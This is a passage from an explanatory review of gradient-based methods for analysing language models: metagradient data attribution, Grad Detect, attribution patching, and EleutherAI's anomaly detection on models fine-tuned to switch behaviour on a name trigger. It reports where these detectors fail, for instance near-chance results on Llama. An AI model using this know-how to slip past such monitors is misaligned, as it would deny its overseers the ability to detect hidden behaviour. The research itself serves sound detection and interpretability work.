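Randomness is part of the difficulty, because two networks trained on the same data start from different weights and see the examples in a different order. *MAGIC* (2025) therefore predicts how one particular training run would have turned out with different data. It reports nearly perfect predictions for language models and image classifiers. MAGIC differentiates through the entire training process to compute a metagradient, the derivative of the final model's output with respect to the weight given to each training example. Unlike TracIn, it includes the effect of each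 training step on all later steps.

*Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) explains that a single metagradient can be used to predict how removing any set of training examples would change a model's output. If the entries for two examples are 0.3 and −0.1, removing both should change the output by −0.2. The prediction is a linear approximation, so it can become less accurate when many examples are removed at once. Computing a metagradient takes about as much compute as training the model, and each test output needs a separate metagradient. Despite the compute required, *GUILD* (2026) uses metagradients in robotics to decide which further demonstrations to collect.

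## Gradient features for errors and anomalies in language models

Comparing gradient directions can help choose training data for a language model, and a similar comparison can help predict whether the model will answer a question correctly. A language model produces text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. At each step it works like a classifier, computing a logit for every token in its vocabulary and turning the logits into probabilities with softmax. A whole text has no single class score to differentiate, so researchers usually choose a reply *r* to the prompt *x* and compute its loss:

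$$\mathcal{L}(x, r) = -\frac{1}{|r|} \sum_{t=1}^{|r|} \log p(r_t \mid x, r_{<t})$$

The loss is the average negative log-probability of the reply's tokens, each predicted from the prompt and the tokens before it. If a reply has two tokens with probabilities 0.5 and 0.1, its loss is (0.69 + 2.30)/2 = 1.50. The model doesn't have to generate the reply itself.

Researchers can take the gradient of this loss with respect to the model's weights or its activations. For yes-or-no questions, they can also take the gradient of the "Yes" logit minus the "No" logit.

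### How Grad Detect works

Kamat, Blake and Werness (2026), in *Grad Detect*, use weight gradients to predict three outcomes: a correct answer, an incorrect one, or no answer because the model declines. Their method has four steps:

1. Follow the question with a fixed probe reply, either "Sure" or "Unfortunately", and backpropagate the loss on that reply. In each layer, keep only the gradient for the last weight matrix of the feed-forward network.
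2. Do this for many questions whose outcomes are known, and average the gradients for each outcome. This gives three reference gradients per layer.
3. For a new question, compute the cosine similarity between its gradient and each reference gradient, layer by layer. GradCon makes a similar comparison in an autoencoder.
4. Feed the similarities into a small transformer that predicts the outcome.

For a 36-layer model, step 3 reduces a gradient with a huge number of entries to 108 similarities. The language model's weights stay fixed throughout.

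The gradient depends on the question and the probe reply, but not on the model's answer. Grad Detect therefore predicts whether the model will answer a question correctly, but it can't distinguish a right answer from a wrong one to the same question.

Xie, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *GradSafe*, had already used the reply "Sure" and cosine similarity to detect harmful prompts. Sheta, Deuja and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?*, found that this detector did much worse when the harmless conversations were real instead of artificial, and performed close to chance on a different model.

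### Results on eleven models

Kamat and colleagues tested eleven models with 1 to 12 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Falcon, Gemma and SmolLM families. The questions came from four sets: TriviaQA (general knowledge), SciQ (science), PopQA (facts about obscure subjects) and TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions). Another language model compared each answer with the known one and labelled it correct or incorrect. The researchers then balanced the two groups, so guessing would be right half the time. They say they used half of the questions for the reference gradients and half to train the classifier, but they don't describe the test questions.

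Grad Detect distinguished correct from incorrect answers with 71% to 78% accuracy, and answers from refusals with 94% to 99%. Larger models gave slightly better results within each family. On TriviaQA, the AUROCs for correctness include:

| Method | What it uses | Qwen2.5, 3 billion | Gemma 3, 12 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-assessment | The model's judgment of its own answer | 0.55 | 0.57 |
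| Self-consistency | Agreement among 5 answers | 0.65 | 0.68 |
| Activation probe | Hidden values in the last layer | 0.74 | 0.77 |
| Confidence | Highest softmax probability | 0.76 | 0.79 |
| Semantic entropy | Variety of meanings among 10 answers | 0.78 | 0.81 |
| Grad Detect, last 5 layers | Weight gradients | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| Grad Detect, all layers | Weight gradients | 0.84 | 0.86 |

Kamat and colleagues report a gain of 3 to 8 percentage points in accuracy over confidence baselines. On TriviaQA, the gain over softmax confidence ranged from 4.6 to 7.2 points. They also report a lead of 10 to 12 points over semantic entropy, but their table shows 3.2 to 5.8.

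Grad Detect took 92 milliseconds per question on the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, about twice as long as a forward pass, while semantic entropy took 450. Using only the last five layers cut the time to 68 milliseconds and lowered accuracy from 76.2% to 75.1%. Kamat and colleagues conclude that these layers contain over 97% of the useful signal. But the first five layers alone reached 74.0%, so a lot of the same information is available throughout the network.

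### Do the gradients add anything to activations?

The comparison included a probe trained on activations, which Grad Detect beat by 6.3 to 9.5 points. However, the probe used only the last layer, and Kamat and colleagues report its results only for TriviaQA. It was also a weak baseline, since it did worse than softmax confidence on all eleven models, although they describe it as better in the text. A fair comparison would give a classifier the activations from every layer, since Grad Detect uses gradients from every layer. Without that comparison, the results support Grad Detect as a detector but don't show that gradients contain information that activations lack.

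The abstention results have no baseline. An obvious one is the probability that the model assigns to "Unfortunately" as its reply, which needs only a forward pass. This comparison matters because simple outputs can match a gradient score, as with GradNorm.

The wording of a question may also indicate how hard it is. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) compared a probe of the hidden state with predictions from features of the prompt, such as its words and category. For correctness, the probe improved on the best prompt-based prediction by about 3 percentage points or less, which was within the noise. For telling refusals from made-up answers, it improved on a prediction from the prompt's words by 7.4 points. The paper's explanation is that the model itself determines whether it refuses, so its hidden state must encode the refusal. Whether an answer is correct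 depends on the world, and the model may have no internal record of that. This would also explain why Grad Detect predicts refusals so much better than errors.

*GRADE* (2026) uses gradients to detect gaps in a model's knowledge, because adding retrieved documents to a prompt can greatly change the last layer's hidden states even if the documents don't help answer the question. It estimates how many dimensions the gradient occupies relative to the hidden states, and trains a probe on how this ratio changes across layers.

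Drechsel and Herbold (2026), in *Gradients for Interventions and Activation Values for Detection*, made a more controlled comparison of activations, activation gradients and weight gradients in ten language models. Their 15 tasks involved recognizing features of a text, such as whether a pronoun is male or female. For each kind of signal, they subtracted the values for one word from those for an alternative in the same sentence, and averaged the differences over many sentences to get a direction. Directions from activations were best for detecting a feature, while those from gradients were best for changing the model's behaviour, which they tested by adding the directions to its activations or weights.

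Activations had an advantage in the detection test because Drechsel and Herbold recorded them at the word itself but took the activation gradients at the position just before it. Their tasks also didn't include detecting wrong answers. Still, the results are evidence against the assumption that gradients, because they describe more of the network, are generally better for detection.

### Attribution patching

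Gradients can also estimate how much each part of a model contributes to its output. The direct method, activation patching, uses two similar prompts, for example ones with different names. Researchers run the model on one prompt, replace one component's activation with its value from the other prompt, and measure the change in the output. This requires a separate run for each component, such as each of the 1,024 attention heads in Mistral 7B.

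Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, replaced these runs with a linear approximation. If *M* is the output of interest, *a* is a component's activation and *a′* is the replacement, the estimated effect is

$$\hat{\Delta} = \frac{\partial M}{\partial a} \cdot (a' - a)$$

*AtP* (2024) explains that two forward passes and one backward pass give an estimate for every component for a pair of prompts. The formula resembles gradient times input, but it uses internal activations and compares them with a chosen replacement instead of zero.

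Attribution patching also has the same weakness. Suppose a later layer computes *M* = 3·ReLU(*a* − 1), and *a* is 2. Replacing *a* with 0 lowers *M* from 3 to 0. The derivative at *a* = 2 is 3, so attribution patching predicts a change of 3·(0 − 2) = −6, twice the real effect, because it doesn't account for the ReLU outputting 0 when *a* is below 1.

Errors of this kind are common. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) found only a weak relationship between estimated and measured effects (R² = 0.27), with the estimates averaging about twice the measured effects. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) found no significant correlation between the two in one model that controls robots from images and instructions.

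Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, traced most of the error to nonlinear steps in later parts of the network, as in the example, rather than in the component itself. They add a second-order term to the estimate:

$$\hat{\Delta}_2 = \hat{\Delta} + \tfrac{1}{2}\, \delta^\top H \delta, \qquad \delta = a' - a$$

Here *H* contains the second derivatives of *M* with respect to the activation. Computing this term takes one more backward pass. Dividing the change in activation into five steps and correcting each step reduced the error by up to 82% on Llama 3.1 8B.

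Another option is to measure a few effects directly. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) found that four components of GPT-2 accounted for 80% of the error.

### Models with two ways of answering

EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, tested whether these estimated effects could reveal that a model is behaving abnormally. This approach, called mechanistic anomaly detection, is meant to flag unusual internal behaviour without having to understand it or know its cause in advance.

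To create a known anomaly, the researchers fine-tuned Mistral 7B on twelve datasets of questions. The model learned to answer correctly when the prompt contained a name from one group, such as Alice, and to follow a rule that was only sometimes right when it contained a name from another group, such as Bob. The questions in one dataset, for example, are about whether a character thinks that a city's population is above a certain number. The model didn't learn the two behaviours well enough on two of the datasets, so the analysis covers the other ten.

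The detectors learned what was normal from easy questions with four of the Alice-like names. The test used hard questions and new names from both groups, so a detector couldn't succeed just by recognizing a familiar name.

For the gradient features, EleutherAI used attribution patching to estimate how the difference between the "Yes" and "No" logits would change if each attention head's activation were replaced by its average. The other detectors used the activations directly. For both kinds of feature, the researchers measured how far a new example was from the normal ones, using either the Mahalanobis distance or the local outlier factor, which checks whether an example is more isolated than its nearest neighbours.

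Activations gave the best average result, an AUROC of 0.871, while the best detector based on attribution patching reached 0.853. When the detectors could also use unlabelled test examples, the gap widened, with activations at 0.936 and attribution patching at 0.864.

The scores behind these averages varied widely between datasets. The Mahalanobis distance on activations scored at least 0.988 on seven of the ten. But on a test of whether one sentence follows from another, it scored only 0.568, while attribution patching with the local outlier factor reached 0.925. No method worked consistently on science questions or on judging whether a text is positive or negative. The science questions were a particularly hard test because over 95% of the correct answers were "true" in the training examples and "false" in the test examples.

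The two kinds of feature succeeded on different datasets, but neither of two simple ways of combining them beat activations alone on average. Joining the features into one list kept the near-perfect results on many datasets but scored 0.468 on the sentence test, for an overall average of 0.850. Averaging the two anomaly scores raised the sentence result to 0.909 but lowered others, for an overall average of 0.843. On multiplication, for example, it scored 0.896, compared with 1.000 for activations alone.

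The choice of components may also have limited how well the gradient features worked. When EleutherAI compared matching Alice and Bob prompts, a connection between the feed-forward networks of the last two layers seemed to contribute heavily to the switch in behaviour on several datasets. Features based on attention heads can't isolate that connection. But finding it required known examples of the anomaly, which a detector wouldn't have.

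### Weaker detection on Llama

EleutherAI had kept Llama 3.1 8B aside to check the methods on a second model. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, report these average AUROCs:

| Features | Anomaly score | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activations | Local outlier factor | 0.846 | 0.762 |
| Activations | Mahalanobis distance | 0.816 | 0.741 |
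| Attribution patching | Local outlier factor | 0.850 | 0.730 |
| Attribution patching | Mahalanobis distance | 0.827 | 0.639 |

Detection on Llama remained good for arithmetic, where the average over all detectors was at least 0.89 on each dataset. On the other five datasets with reported results, the averages were between 0.42 and 0.53, close to guessing or worse. Llama hadn't properly learned the two behaviours on three of those five, so there was little to detect. It had learned them for city populations and for positive and negative texts, but the averages there were still only 0.494 and 0.528.

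In a follow-up report, EleutherAI found that detection worked well when the average activations for Alice and Bob prompts were far apart, and that these averages were closer together in Llama. Attribution patching did substantially better than activations on positive and negative texts, but this was an exception. The group concluded that a model can develop important abnormal behaviour that these methods don't reliably detect, and gave the work a lower priority.

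Johnston and colleagues likewise conclude that no detector was effective across all models and tasks. They find some evidence that attribution patching provides information separate from activations. Across datasets and layers, the results of two activation detectors correlated at 0.97, but those of an activation detector and an attribution detector correlated at 0.60. In some cases, attribution patching did modestly better than chance where activations failed completely, and the reverse was much less common. A user would still need to know in advance which detector to trust, or find a better way to combine them.

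### Adversarial images

EleutherAI also tried the detectors on adversarial images. The Mahalanobis distance on activations detected them with an AUROC of about 0.8, depending on the layer, when the images were given to an ordinary classifier, but it did no better than chance with a classifier built to resist such images. Attribution patching was slightly better than chance on the resistant classifier, with similar results across layers, but its accuracy on the ordinary classifier varied greatly from layer to layer. The experiment was exploratory and used only one resistant classifier, and EleutherAI didn't test whether an attacker could design images that also fool the detectors.
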